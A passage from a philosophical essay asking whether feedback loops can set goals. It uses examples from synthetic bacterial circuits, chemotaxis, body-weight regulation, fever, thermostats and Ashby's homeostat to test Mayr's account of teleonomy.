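Each pairing removes one molecule of each kind and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The pairing term therefore disappears when we subtract the second equation from the first:

d(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/d*t* = μ − θ*x*

When the loop is at rest, the left side is zero, so *x* must be μ/θ. If μ is 10 molecules a minute and θ is 2 a minute for each molecule of X, then *x* is 10/2 = 5. If *x* is 7, the cell makes 14 molecules of Z₂ a minute but only 10 of Z₁, so the surplus of Z₁ shrinks by 4 a minute and the production of X slows. If *x* is 3, the cell makes only 6 molecules of Z₂ a minute, so the surplus grows by 4 a minute. The surplus is a running total of past errors, which makes this integral control.

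The value at which *x* settles does not depend on how fast the cell breaks down X. If that speed doubles, Z₁ builds up until production has doubled as well, and *x* returns to 5. Simpler feedback does not do this. Suppose that a protein only slows its own production, so that the cell makes 30/(1 + *x*) molecules a minute and breaks down *x* of them. Here *x* also settles at 5, but if breakdown doubles, it drops to about 3.4 and stays there. When Briat and colleagues simulated 8,000 cells and suddenly doubled one of the production rates, the average returned to its old value with the four reactions but not with a simpler feedback.

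The result holds only if the loop settles. Without random fluctuations, some combinations of rates would make *x* swing up and down forever. Molecules in real cells meet by chance, and Briat and colleagues found that the resulting fluctuations steady the average over many cells, although the amount in any one cell remains noisy.

No molecule in this loop corresponds to the number 5, and neither does the position or voltage of any part of the cell. The constant production rate of Z₁, μ, is the closest thing to a setting, but it fixes the value only together with θ. With the same μ and a θ of 1, *x* would settle at 10. The cell resembles the thermostat with the badly made strip because the sensor helps determine the result in both. More importantly, the amount of X does not affect μ, just as the warmth of the room does not move the thermostat's contact.

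### Building the loop in bacteria

In *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019) built this loop in living *E. coli*. For Z₁ and Z₂ they used two proteins from another bacterium: SigW, which switches on certain genes, and RsiW, which binds to SigW and holds it inactive. SigW switches on the gene for a third protein, AraC, which serves as X, and AraC switches on the gene for RsiW. The cells made a green fluorescent protein along with AraC, so their brightness showed how much AraC they contained.

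Two chemicals in the growth medium adjusted the rates. One made the cells produce more SigW, which raised the level at which the fluorescence settled. The other, the sugar arabinose, made them produce more RsiW, which lowered that level. The team then disturbed the circuit by making the cells produce an enzyme that destroys AraC and the fluorescent protein. The brightness hardly changed, whereas in cells without the feedback it fell by more than 40% under most of the conditions tested.

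In another version, Aoki and colleagues replaced the fluorescent protein with an enzyme that the bacteria needed to grow. When the temperature dropped from 37 to 30 °C, bacteria with the loop kept growing at the same rate, while those without it slowed markedly. Cold slows many reactions at once, but this need not change *x*, because *x* depends on the ratio μ/θ. If the cold halved both μ and θ in the example above, *x* would be 5/1, which is still 5.

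The real circuit differs slightly from the equations because genes can produce only so much and a growing cell dilutes its proteins, so the running total of past errors leaks away. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ pair up almost instantly, each molecule of Z₁ produces one molecule of X a minute, and the cell at first breaks down X at a rate of one a minute for every molecule present. If dilution removes Z₁ at 10% a minute, *x* settles at about 4.8 instead of 5, and at about 4.5 once the breakdown rate doubles. Aoki and colleagues kept the error too small to notice only over about a threefold range of outputs. Outside that range, the disturbance shifted the level, although less than it did without feedback.

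### What swimming bacteria regulate

*E. coli* also has integral feedback of its own. The bacterium swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. Its receptors cause tumbles when active, and attractants, such as some nutrients, make the receptors less active. Adding an attractant therefore lengthens the runs. If the concentration then stays the same everywhere, the bacterium soon goes back to tumbling as often as before.

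Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, explained this return with two enzymes. One attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active. The other removes the tags, but only from active receptors. If the first enzyme works at a constant speed *V*ᵣ, the top speed of the second is *V*ᵦ, and *A* is the receptors' activity, the number of tags changes at the rate

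*V*ᵣ − *V*ᵦ*A*/(*K* + *A*)

where *K* is the activity at which the second enzyme reaches half its top speed. This rate is zero when *A* = *KV*ᵣ/(*V*ᵦ − *V*ᵣ). With a *K* of 10 and speeds of 1 and 3, the activity comes to rest at 5. If an attractant pushes it down to 2, the second enzyme removes only 0.5 tags for each one that the first attaches. The tags build up and raise the activity until it is 5 again. The concentration of the attractant is not in the formula, so the activity returns to the same value in a weak solution and in a stronger one.

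The formula does include the amounts of the enzymes, however, so 50% more of the first enzyme would raise the resting activity from 5 to 10. Barkai and Leibler's model thus predicts that bacteria should return accurately to their resting activity, but that this activity should differ from cell to cell. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this by varying the amounts of the proteins. The bacteria's steady behaviour changed a great deal, but the accuracy of the return did not. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, then showed that the model contains integral control, in which the tags record past errors, and argued that any mechanism that returns so reliably must contain it in some form.

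These differences matter for Mayr's account because they occur between bacteria with identical genes. Barkai and Leibler attribute them to chance, since a cell contains so few molecules of the tagging enzyme that the number varies considerably. The genes specify the enzymes, and therefore the kind of loop, but not the exact value a particular cell's loop returns to.

The loop regulates the activity of the receptors, not the supply of food. It does not compare the food around the cell with a desired amount, and a bacterium in a rich but uniform broth tumbles as often as one in a poor broth. The loop lets the cell detect changes in food concentration. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* analyses it as a differentiator, a device whose output depends on how fast its input is changing. While the bacterium swims toward food, the concentration keeps rising and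 the tags lag behind, so the receptors are less active than at rest and the runs in that direction last longer.

*Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that a bacterium finding its way to food can keep its receptors away from their resting activity, which is the feedback loop's set point. If that set point were the bacterium's goal, the bacterium would be failing for as long as it swam successfully toward food. So if reaching food is a goal of the bacterium, we can't identify that goal from this loop's set point.

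### A water tank

Suppose water runs into a tank at 6 litres a minute, and the drain lets out half the tank's contents a minute. At 12 litres the drain removes 6 litres a minute, so the level stays there. If someone pours in another 4 litres, the drain at first removes 8 litres a minute, and the level sinks back to 12. Twelve litres is only a settling point, a level at which the two flows balance, although the tank behaves as if it had a set point.

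The difference appears when the disturbance lasts. If the inflow rises to 9 litres a minute and stays there, the level rises to 18, where the drain removes 9 litres a minute. An integral controller would keep opening the drain wider while the level was above 12, and the level would settle back at 12 with the drain letting out three quarters of the content a minute.

The tank's level is the inflow divided by the drain rate, 6/0.5, and the level of X in the cell is also a ratio of two rates, μ/θ. A system therefore doesn't have a set point just because a ratio of rates fixes its level. It matters which processes those rates describe. The tank's rates describe the flow of the water itself, so a disturbance to the water changes them. The cell's rates describe how it makes Z₁ and Z₂, and the cell can produce or break down X faster without altering either. This protection is limited, because raising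 μ alone would change *x*, just as extra inflow changes the water level.

By a loose definition, the tank has negative feedback, because a rise in the level increases the outflow, which lowers the level again. Researchers who study body weight disagree about whether to call such cases feedback. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, speak of "passive feedback", while Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, describe much the same thing but say that a settling point arises "without any need for feedback control". Anyone who claims that feedback is enough for a goal therefore has to say whether the claim covers the tank, which Nagel excluded along with the marble.

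### Does body weight have a set point?

An average 45-year-old man in western Europe uses about 5,180 megajoules (MJ) of energy a year. Speakman and colleagues calculate that if he gains the usual half a kilogram in that time, he has eaten only 0.27% more than he used. This close match does not show that the body regulates its weight very precisely, though many people have concluded that it must. The inflow and outflow of an unregulated tank come to match exactly if water drains faster as the level rises.

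In 1953 the physiologist Gordon Kennedy proposed that fat produces a signal that the brain compares with a target. The discovery of leptin in 1994 seemed to confirm this. Fat cells release this hormone in proportion to the amount of fat, and it reduces appetite. People who lack a working leptin gene are extremely hungry and become very obese. But leptin is at most the sensor's signal, and its discovery did not reveal what the brain compares it with.

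The rival explanation treats fat like the water in the tank. Speakman and colleagues imagine a 70 kg person who eats and uses 12 MJ a day, then cuts intake to 9 MJ. The person loses weight, and because a smaller body uses less energy, the loss stops when the body uses only 9 MJ a day. When the person goes back to eating 12 MJ, the weight returns to 70 kg. Nothing in this process stores 70 kg as a target, though an observer might think the body had been defending that weight.

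This passive explanation is incomplete because it leaves out appetite. In the Minnesota Experiment, which Ancel Keys and his colleagues published in 1950, volunteers lost a quarter of their weight on a very restricted diet. Afterwards they regained it faster than they would have by returning to their old meals, which suggests that they overate. Correction also occurs in the other direction. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes two rhesus monkeys that responded to prolonged overfeeding by eating nothing for up to 35 days.

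Dieters know they are dieting, so their later hunger might come partly from that knowledge. Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani (2025), in *Body weight regulation models in humans*, therefore emphasize the effects of SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. People who take them lose energy every day without noticing, yet they lose less weight than the missing energy predicts, so something makes up for part of the energy loss without any conscious decision.

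A single fixed set point does not easily explain other facts. The share of adults with obesity worldwide rose from 4.6% in 1980 to 14.0% in 2019, and people tend to gain weight when they marry or move from Asia to a western country. One could say that their set points rose. A set point can move, as a thermostat's does when someone turns the dial, so Speakman and colleagues go too far when they object that a set point that moves with marital status is no longer a set point. But their objection does apply if the only evidence that the set point moved is the change in weight, because any weight would then fit the theory.

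The body could actively correct its fat level without storing a target. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* models an animal's steady fat level as the point where two lines cross on a graph. One line shows how much fat the animal ends up with at a given food intake, and it slopes upward. The other shows how much the animal chooses to eat at a given fat level, and it slopes downward. Appetite responds to fat in this model, but neither relationship includes the steady level as a target. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues nevertheless list the model among those with a predetermined body weight, which confuses a value we can calculate with a value the body uses.

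Speakman and Hall (2023), in *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, report that control theory connects the two sides by treating a set point and a purely passive balance as the two ends of a scale of feedback gain, the strength of the correction. Suppose a pump removes *g* litres a minute from the tank for every litre above 12, and adds *g* litres a minute for every litre below 12. With an inflow of 9 litres a minute, the level settles at (9 + 12*g*)/(0.5 + *g*).

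| Strength of the pump, *g* | Resting level in litres |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2.5 | 13 |
| 5.5 | 12.5 |

The level moves smoothly from the settling point toward the set point, so on this measure the difference is one of degree. But a tank either has a pump with a 12 built into it or does not, and we may not be able to tell which from the water level alone. With *g* at 1, the level changes at a rate of 21 − 1.5*V* litres a minute, where *V* is the volume. A plain tank with an extra 12 litres a minute of inflow and a drain three times as strong would follow the same equation. For the same reason, we cannot establish from a graph of someone's weight alone that the brain holds a target. Researchers have to find the signals and interfere with them.

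Another proposal, the dual intervention point model, has two limits instead of a single target. The body corrects its weight only below the lower limit or above the upper one, and in between the weight drifts with habits and surroundings. The model predicts that if very lean people and people with obesity both went without food, the lean ones would respond more strongly, because only they would be below their lower limit. A set point predicts similar responses in both groups. One piece of evidence against the model is that many people with obesity struggle to lose even 5% of their weight, although they should be far above any lower limit. Trial results conflict on whether such people become hungrier as they lose weight.

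Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues conclude that nobody has done the experiments that would decide between these models. Nobody knows which quantity the body regulates, though candidates include total weight, fat, lean tissue and stored carbohydrate. The evidence is good enough to reject a purely passive balance, but it does not establish that the brain stores a target weight.

### Fever

Fever shows that the set point for body temperature can change, although textbooks often use it as the standard example of a fixed one. During an infection, signals from the immune system lead to the production of prostaglandin E₂, which acts on temperature-regulating nerve cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. The patient then shivers, turns pale as blood vessels in the skin narrow, and reaches for a blanket at a temperature that would have felt comfortable the day before.

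Suppose a patient's temperature rises from 37 to 39 degrees during a fever and later falls. At 38 degrees, the patient shivers on the way up but sweats on the way down. The temperature, muscles, blood vessels and sweat glands are the same both times, so the value the body corrects toward must have changed. A healthy runner who reaches 38 degrees also sweats, because exercise has raised the temperature but not the target. Aspirin supports the same explanation. It blocks the production of prostaglandins and brings down a fever, but it hardly lowers a normal temperature.

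The direction in which a system corrects its temperature shows where the target is, even while the temperature is still far from it. When someone explains weight gain by a higher set point, this independent evidence of the target is missing.

Fever does not show that the brain stores a single target temperature. Some physiologists, among them Andrej Romanovsky, argue that shivering, sweating, the narrowing of blood vessels and the search for warmth belong to separate loops, each with its own threshold. If sweating starts above 37.2°C and shivering below 36.5°C, the temperature will stay between the two, and an observer may report a set point of about 37°C, although no part of the body stores that value. Brain damage can impair some of these loops and spare others. Rats with injuries to the front of the hypothalamus regulate their temperature poorly by shivering and similar reflexes, but they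 still press a lever to turn on a heat lamp when they are cold.

If the loops are separate, fever must raise several thresholds together, which a single chemical signal could do. A single set point would still be a convenient summary of how the loops behave in fever, but the brain would not store it in any one place. Separate loops also fit the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view of adaptation. As Šekrst (2026) describes it in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, an animal keeps variables such as temperature within the limits it needs to survive, which does not require an exact target.

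### What has to exist beforehand

*Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger, 2007) defines information control as the ability to use signals to attain or maintain a specific goal. Definitions like this settle the dispute with Mayr too quickly, because they make the goal come first by definition. It is more useful to ask which part of a particular loop has to be in place before the correction starts.

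In a thermostat, the position of the contact fixes the value. Mayr is right that a thermostat only maintains a temperature that has been set, whoever or whatever sets it. The bacterial loop supports his view less. Two rates have to be in place, and X must not affect them, so something material does exist beforehand, as he required. But the rates are not instructions and contain no blueprint of the result. Mayr could reply that genes code for the proteins involved. They do, but Aoki's team changed the value by adding chemicals to the medium, and it changes by chance in swimming bacteria. Neither change requires altering a gene.

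A target value can be set "beforehand" in the sense that it comes before each correction, and still be newer than the loop that makes the corrections. In a fever, for example, the target of 39 degrees exists before the shivering it causes, but not before the infection.

The water tank has feedback with no value given in advance. It returns to its level after someone adds a bucketful of water, but moves to a new level when the inflow changes permanently. If its goal is whatever level the flows produce, the tank can never fail to reach it, and calling that level a goal adds nothing to calling it an end state.

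## Whether feedback can choose a goal or only pursue one

A feedback loop with a set point can pursue a goal, bringing about a given end despite disturbances. Mayr argued that feedback never selects the goal. His argument is short and persuasive, but it conflates starting a behaviour with setting its goal.

### The householder and the naval officer

Mayr thought that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had been right to call goal-directed behaviour active, but had missed the crucial point. In the passages that Junger collected, his argument has four steps:

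1. Feedback corrects errors, so it improves the precision with which a system reaches a goal.
2. The real mark of goal-seeking behaviour is that some mechanism initiates it, not that some mechanism makes it more precise.
3. In the usual examples of feedback, a person outside the loop does the important work. The person who sets a thermostat determines the temperature of the house. The naval officer who releases a torpedo determines which ship it will head for, and when.
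4. Feedback therefore does not determine goal-seeking. It only helps to carry out a program.

The second step is about starting a behaviour, but the thermostat in the third step is an example of fixing a goal. Suppose a householder turns the dial to 20 degrees in June, when the house is already warm, and the heating doesn't come on until a cold night in October. The householder fixed the goal in June, and the cold started the behaviour four months later. A time switch that turns on the heating at six every morning also starts the behaviour, but it doesn't affect the temperature at which the thermostat stops it.

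On that October night, the thermostat itself turned on the heater because the room was colder than the setting. If goal-seeking is defined by a mechanism that initiates it, the thermostat has such a mechanism. Mayr's argument works only if goal-seeking is defined by whatever sets the goal.

An officer who fires an acoustic torpedo into a crowded harbour starts its run but doesn't determine which ship it will hit. The torpedo may turn toward a louder ship or a noisemaker, because its designers built it to follow sound. The difference between starting the run and choosing the target is easy to miss because the officer seems to do both with one order.

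Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, give a better reason to care about how behaviour starts, which is to tell whether the goal was already shaping it. They require an action to be related to its goal from the beginning. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note while out walking was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up. They don't require an inner trigger, since they allow the beginning to be gradual and partly due to outside events.

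In this version, Mayr could have argued that behaviour is goal-directed because of whatever fixes its goal. Since correction does not fix the goal of a thermostat or a torpedo, he could then have concluded that correction is not what makes behaviour goal-directed. This argument no longer relies on initiation, and it is harder to answer.

### Does it matter who set the thermostat?

Even the improved argument depends on the householder, and Mayr himself had given a reason to leave the householder out. He wrote that the origin of a program is "quite immaterial" to whether the process it controls is teleonomic. The householder is only the origin of the thermostat's setting, and the thermostat goes on holding the house at 20 degrees if the householder goes away for a fortnight. Mayr cannot consistently count the origin of the setting against the thermostat while treating the origin of a bird's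 program as irrelevant.

His best reply is that the setting itself is the program. The position of the thermostat's contact is physical, exists before the heater comes on and determines the temperature. The householder put it there, as natural selection put a program in the bird. On this view, one part of the thermostat holds the goal and other parts pursue it, and we can tell them apart by experiment. Moving the contact changes the temperature the room reaches, while fitting a faster heater that switches on and off in the same way only gets the room to the same temperature sooner.

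The reply makes Mayr consistent, but it gives the thermostat a program and therefore a goal, which he denied in 1992 when he called artefacts mere analogues. It also makes the program part of the feedback loop, because the contact's position specifies 20 degrees only in combination with the strip. This use of "program" is close to the very wide sense in which Mayr's view no longer conflicts with the 1943 account.

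The reply also does not specify what can move the contact. A householder can move it by hand, but another feedback loop can also move it.

### One loop setting another's target

Powers argued for some thirty years that animals are collections of feedback loops. In *Living Control Systems*, he describes a house that stays at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by day and 62 at night because a small computer lowers the thermostat's setting every evening. Powers does not answer Mayr with this example, because the computer follows a timetable that someone entered, which is a program.

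But a loop could replace the timetable. Suppose a second device in the house holds the weekly fuel bill at 100. It lowers the thermostat by one degree for every 10 the bill is above 100, and raises it by one degree for every 10 the bill is below. Each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors adds 5 to the bill, so when it is 0 °C outside and the thermostat is set to 20 °C, the bill is 100. Then the outside temperature falls to −6 °C and stays there.

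| Week of cold weather | Thermostat setting | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 130 |
| 2 | 17 | 115 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 107.5 |
| 4 | 14.75 | 103.75 |

The setting approaches 14 degrees, at which the bill is 5 × (14 + 6) = 100. Feedback from the bill selected this temperature, which nobody chose and neither device contained when the cold began. It is a genuine target because the thermostat corrects toward it. If someone opens a window, the heater runs until the room is back at the setting. Mayr's remark that a person determines the temperature of the house is false here, except indirectly, because a person determined the bill.

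The bill device, though, could only select a value for something the thermostat already controlled, and could not have made it control humidity instead. It selected 14 degrees only to keep the bill at 100. Someone still had to choose the 100 and the rule of one degree for every 10.

Powers thinks the nervous system is built this way on a much larger scale. The lowest level has 600 to 800 small loops, each of which controls the strain that sensors detect in one tendon. Higher loops set the target strain for these loops, and still higher loops set the targets for those. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, explains why the higher loops have to set targets rather than command the muscles directly. If a higher loop made a muscle contract harder without changing the target strain, the tendon loop would treat the extra strain as an error and cancel it.

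Several higher loops can send signals to the same tendon loop, which responds to their sum. If one sends 8 and another sends −3, the tendon loop's target is 5, although neither higher loop specified 5. Higher loops also have to be slower, for the same reason that the bill device has to wait for a week's bill before it changes the thermostat. Powers estimates a delay of about 50 milliseconds at the bottom of the hierarchy and up to a second at the top.

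Powers did not claim to be a brain researcher, and he offered the hierarchy as feasible rather than established. The house example shows that feedback *can* select a target for another loop, but whether most animal goals arise this way is a separate question about nervous systems. In his scheme, people control eleven kinds of experience, from the intensity of a sensation up to whole systems such as a self or a science. Programs are ninth, below principles. A program can therefore set targets for the loops below it and still be corrected by those above it. Mayr's contrast between a program and the feedback that carries it out does not allow for this.

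### Ashby's homeostat

The bill device changes the thermostat by a rule worked out in advance. The homeostat, a machine Ashby (1952) described in *Design for a Brain*, had no rule for finding the right change. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's position controlled a current that its unit sent to the other three, and the currents from those units pushed the magnet one way or the other. Depending on how the units were connected, the magnets either settled at the centre and returned there after a push, or swung further and further away.

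Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, each of which changed the direction or strength of the unit's connections, using values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch stepped from one position to the next, without any calculation of which would help, until the magnet came back within the limit.

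In one test with a single unit, Ashby twice reversed a connection, so that the unit amplified every push instead of resisting it. The first time, the next switch position happened to work. The second time, the switch passed through three positions that failed before stopping at one that worked. In another test, he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The machine settled into an arrangement that was stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when he removed it.

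If someone connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it will respond to a slight roll by rolling the aircraft further, until it crashes. A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake only until the roll reached the limit, and would then start trying other connections. The homeostat thus selects *how* to correct, which an ordinary thermostat cannot do.

Feedback does not select the goal it corrects toward. Ashby writes that the machines he has described up to that point "sought a constant goal", which for the homeostat was the central position of the magnets. He fixed the limit of 45 degrees, the stock of connections, and the rule that crossing the limit makes the switch step.

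Ashby's training experiment shows the division clearly. He pushed the magnet of unit 1 and watched unit 2. If unit 2 moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing the magnet of unit 3 past its limit, which triggered a change in the connections. After two punishments, unit 2 began to move the opposite way, and it did so again in the next two tests. Feedback had selected the response, but Ashby had decided beforehand which response would count as correct.

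Ashby then considered how a machine's goal might change. Suppose the machine keeps an inner variable between 0 and 10, and a sensor converts some outside quantity *a* into that variable. If the sensor transmits 5*a* − 20, the machine will keep *a* between 4 and 6. If the sensor transmits 5*a* + 5, the machine will keep *a* between −1 and 1. The inner limits are still 0 and 10, but the machine now pursues a different goal outside. Similarly, a machine that seeks bright light will seek red places if someone puts a red filter over its sensor, and green places if the filter is green.

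Ashby thought that sex hormones might act in a similar way. The presence or absence of a hormone could switch an animal between two goals, even if the behaviour that pursues each of them is extremely complicated. The complexity would be in the nervous system rather than in the signal that selects the goal. If Ashby is right, whatever selects a goal need not contain anything like the blueprint that Mayr described. Mayr would still be right that something other than the correction itself must select the goal.

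### The top loop

In the house with the fuel device, something had to supply the target of 100. It could be a third loop that lowers the permitted bill whenever the family's savings fall below 1,000. But then something has to supply the 1,000. Every loop that sets another loop's target has a target or limit of its own, and an animal contains a finite number of loops. So the chain has to end in a value that no loop has set, unless it forms a circle.

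Having feedback loops set each other's targets does little to explain where a goal comes from. Suppose each of two loops sets the other's target to 6 plus half its own value. Both settle at 12, because 6 + 12/2 = 12. No higher loop sets their targets and neither loop contains the number 12, but the 6 and the half still have to come from somewhere. If each loop copied the other's value instead, they could agree on 12 or on 50, and nothing would favour one over the other.

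Yin follows the chain upward by repeatedly asking why an animal does what it does. In Yin's view, the questions end at what Ashby called essential variables, such as blood sugar, blood pressure and body temperature, which an animal must keep within limits to stay alive. Survival, on this view, is only a summary of these variables. For blood pressure, sensors in an artery in the neck send signals to the brainstem. According to Yin, neurons there provide the standard of comparison through their built-in firing rate, which no higher loop needs to set.

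Ashby and Powers, both strong advocates of feedback, attribute such standards to inheritance. Ashby lists six things that genes would have to provide for an animal to work like the homeostat, including the essential variables and the limits at which its connections start to change, but not the resulting behaviour. Powers, who credits Ashby with the idea of random reorganisation, says that the reorganising system must get its reference signals from somewhere, and writes, "For lack of a better idea, I'll say DNA." He adds that the signals would have to be concrete, such as a particular level of blood sugar, because a system without language could not use the instruction "survive".

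This concedes a lot to Mayr, but Ashby and Powers think an animal inherits much less than a program for each kind of behaviour. Ashby's example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it, or crouch and stalk it. Eventually it learns to sit where it is neither too hot nor too cold. Ashby thinks the kitten inherits limits on how hot or cold its body may get, and finds the place to sit through feedback. Sitting there then becomes a goal for the kitten, although its genes contain nothing about fires. Mayr could call this an open program, and in 1961 he said that programs that allow behaviour to improve through feedback help an animal to survive. But then feedback determines the kitten's goal as well as how precisely the kitten reaches it.

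Programs lead to the same regress as loops. Mayr says the officer determines where the torpedo goes, but this leaves open what determines the officer's choice. Nahas points out that Mayr would have to find a mental program in the officer, but Mayr had left conscious human purposes out of his analysis. The officer may be following an admiral's orders, and the admiral a minister's. If each of them acts on a program, we can ask where that program came from, just as we asked who set the thermostat. Mayr's chain ends with the genetic program and the natural selection that produced it.

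### Natural selection as the source

Mayr makes two statements about natural selection that seem to conflict. He says that natural selection produces each program and constantly adjusts it according to the value of the end point the program achieves, which could suggest that selection chooses the end point. But he also says that selection only rewards present success and "never sets up future goals".

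The two statements are compatible. If the birds in a population inherit targets for body temperature ranging from 38 to 42 degrees, and those with a target of 40 raise the most young, then after enough generations nearly all the birds will have a target of 40. This happens because some birds leave more descendants than others. Nothing compares the population's average with 40 and adjusts it. Yet each surviving bird has a loop that does correct its own temperature toward 40. A process without a goal can therefore produce systems that have set points, and the regress can end without a first goal-setter.

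Natural selection, which set the birds' target, is feedback only in the loose sense in which a water tank has feedback. Alfred Russel Wallace compared selection to the governor of a steam engine in 1858, as Nahas notes, and in the example departures from 40 do become rarer over time. But if the climate changes and 39 becomes the best temperature, the population will drift to 39, and nothing will pull it back to 40. So 40 is a set point for each bird but a settling point for the population, like the water level in the tank.

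Ashby also compared his machine to natural selection, because both make changes blindly and keep what lasts. But the homeostat rejects an arrangement when a magnet crosses a limit that Ashby built in, while natural selection has no such limit. A variety disappears when it leaves too few descendants.

This way of ending the regress undermines Mayr's original example. Mayr argued that the thermostat does not determine the temperature of the house, because something else put the setting there. Something else also put the setting in the genome, so Nahas concludes that the genetic program is in the position of the thermostat and evolution in that of the householder. But evolution, unlike a householder, does not prefer one outcome to another. Darwin did imagine a "selecting demon" in his notes, and in 1993 Pittendrigh described "Darwin's Demon" as the programmer of the genome, but no such demon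 exists.

Mayr can still decline to ask where the program came from, but then we need not ask where the thermostat's setting came from either. So his argument gives no reason to credit the bird with a goal and deny one to the thermostat, though there may be a difference between them on other grounds.

### Whose goal is it?

Philosophers have long distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic purpose. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from whoever makes or uses the knife. An organism seems to have intrinsic purposes, because its own activity is directed at its growth, survival and reproduction. Nahas argues that Mayr was trying to draw this distinction when he introduced the householder and the officer, but that a program could not supply it because a program's own purpose comes from a designer.

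Yin applies the distinction to reference signals. Engineers design a thermostat so that its user can reach the setting, and the preference for 20 degrees belongs to the user. An animal's reference signals belong to the animal, and other people can influence them only indirectly, for example by withholding food. However, access to a setting cannot determine whose preference it is. Aspirin lowers the raised target in a fever, although the target belongs to the patient. And if someone glued a thermostat's dial so that nobody could change it, the thermostat would not acquire a preference of its own.

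Yin's other reason, that an animal's feedback loops control variables it must regulate to stay alive, is more promising. The philosopher Hans Jonas had built an account of purpose on this idea. In Nahas's retelling, Jonas begins with a pilot steering a ship. The purpose of the voyage belongs to the pilot, not to the pilot and ship together. If a mechanism replaces the pilot, the cyberneticians have to say that the purpose now belongs to the ship and the mechanism together, which Jonas finds absurd. A pilot who merely follows orders is in much the same position as the mechanism, and the purpose belongs to the commander. The commander may be following orders too, and the chain ends only with someone's "ultimate concerns".

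Jonas thinks these concerns rest on something common to all living things. A stone lasts without doing anything, but an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy or it will fall apart, so he says "'to be' is the organism's intrinsic goal". This ends the regress at a being that has needs, rather than at a loop, a program or an ancestor. The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem added that organisms can create new set points when their circumstances change, and that negative feedback is only one part of how they live. Fever is an example of a changed set point, but it doesn't show that anything beyond feedback is involved, because one loop can change another's target.

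Jonas also held that we recognise purpose in other organisms only because we know it from our own experience as living bodies. That is a weak basis for a theory meant to cover bacteria. Organisational accounts keep the emphasis on need but drop the appeal to experience. According to Barandiaran and Rama, a heart ought to pump blood because it and the rest of the body, including the liver and lungs, depend on each other. This mutual dependence also sets a standard for how fast the heart should pump at a given moment. The standard comes from how the body maintains itself now, so it requires neither a designer nor an evolutionary history.

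Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from organs to behaviour. They arrange an agent's goals in levels, with the maintenance of its whole organisation of habits and skills at the top. None of the goals has to exist as a code. In their example, someone at a party wants a glass of ginger ale and finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry. The person goes out to a shop, which has run out, and then to a café, which has some. Each failure leads to a new goal that serves the same higher one. If every route had failed, the person would have given up on ginger ale and looked for another way to enjoy the party. Feedback selects the goals here much as it does in the house with the fuel bill, but the choice is between different kinds of action, not just between temperatures.

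They also argue that a goal can't simply be defined as the state toward which a system tends, because the main goal of every living thing would then be to die. A system has to be able to fail to reach its goal, and the failure has to have consequences for the system itself. When a robot fails at a task, the consequences are usually for its designer. The same is true of the homeostat. Ashby's limit of 45 degrees stands for the limits within which an animal can live, but if the magnet stayed at 60 degrees for a year, the machine would be no worse off.

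Needs do seem to distinguish a kitten from a thermostat. But they do not fully explain goals, because animals pursue many ends that do not help to maintain them. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. It is hard to see how this journey could serve a top goal of self-maintenance, but natural selection explains it easily, because salmon that spawn leave descendants. Barandiaran and Rama apply self-maintenance to a way of behaving as well as to metabolism, so they could say that a person on hunger strike maintains an identity, if not a body, but it is much less clear what identity a dying salmon maintains.

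Nahas avoids this problem by proposing that agents pursue a way of life, which for a salmon can include dying after it spawns. But Nahas describes a way of life as a coherent set of goal-directed activities, so we would already have to know which activities are goal-directed to recognise a way of life. The proposal therefore explains little about what determines a goal.

*Biological agency*, a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, rejects the view, held by some biologists and philosophers, that all organisms have agency, the capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity, and that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it. The paper calls this view theoretically unsound and finds no evidence that it can advance experimental research. It argues that a familiar idea explains the same phenomena better, namely that complex feedback mechanisms operating at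 several scales evolve through natural selection.

This criticism applies to Nahas, who holds that explanations in terms of purpose cannot be reduced to causal ones. It applies less clearly to Barandiaran and Rama, who try to explain how goals arise from physical and behavioural processes and do not claim that mechanisms are irrelevant. In the paper's alternative, feedback explains how an organism holds to a target, and natural selection explains how it came to have that target and not another, so feedback is not sufficient by itself even in this defence of it.

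The charge about research is harder for the organisational accounts to answer. Barandiaran and Rama's main case is a well-known error in infants of about 8 to 12 months. After finding a toy several times in one place, an infant watches an adult hide it in a second place, waits a few seconds, and reaches for the first place again. Barandiaran and Rama interpret this as a failure of coordination between the infant's habits and its goal. This is plausible, but earlier researchers designed the experiments without needing the theory. The result also does not depend on whether finding a toy helps the infant maintain itself.

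## When an inner state represents a goal

Okasha suggests replacing Mayr's program with an inner state that represents the goal and helps explain how a goal-directed process works. The state doesn't have to be conscious, and Okasha treats a conscious aim as a special case. Cognitive scientists explain much of perception and movement by representations that the person is unaware of.

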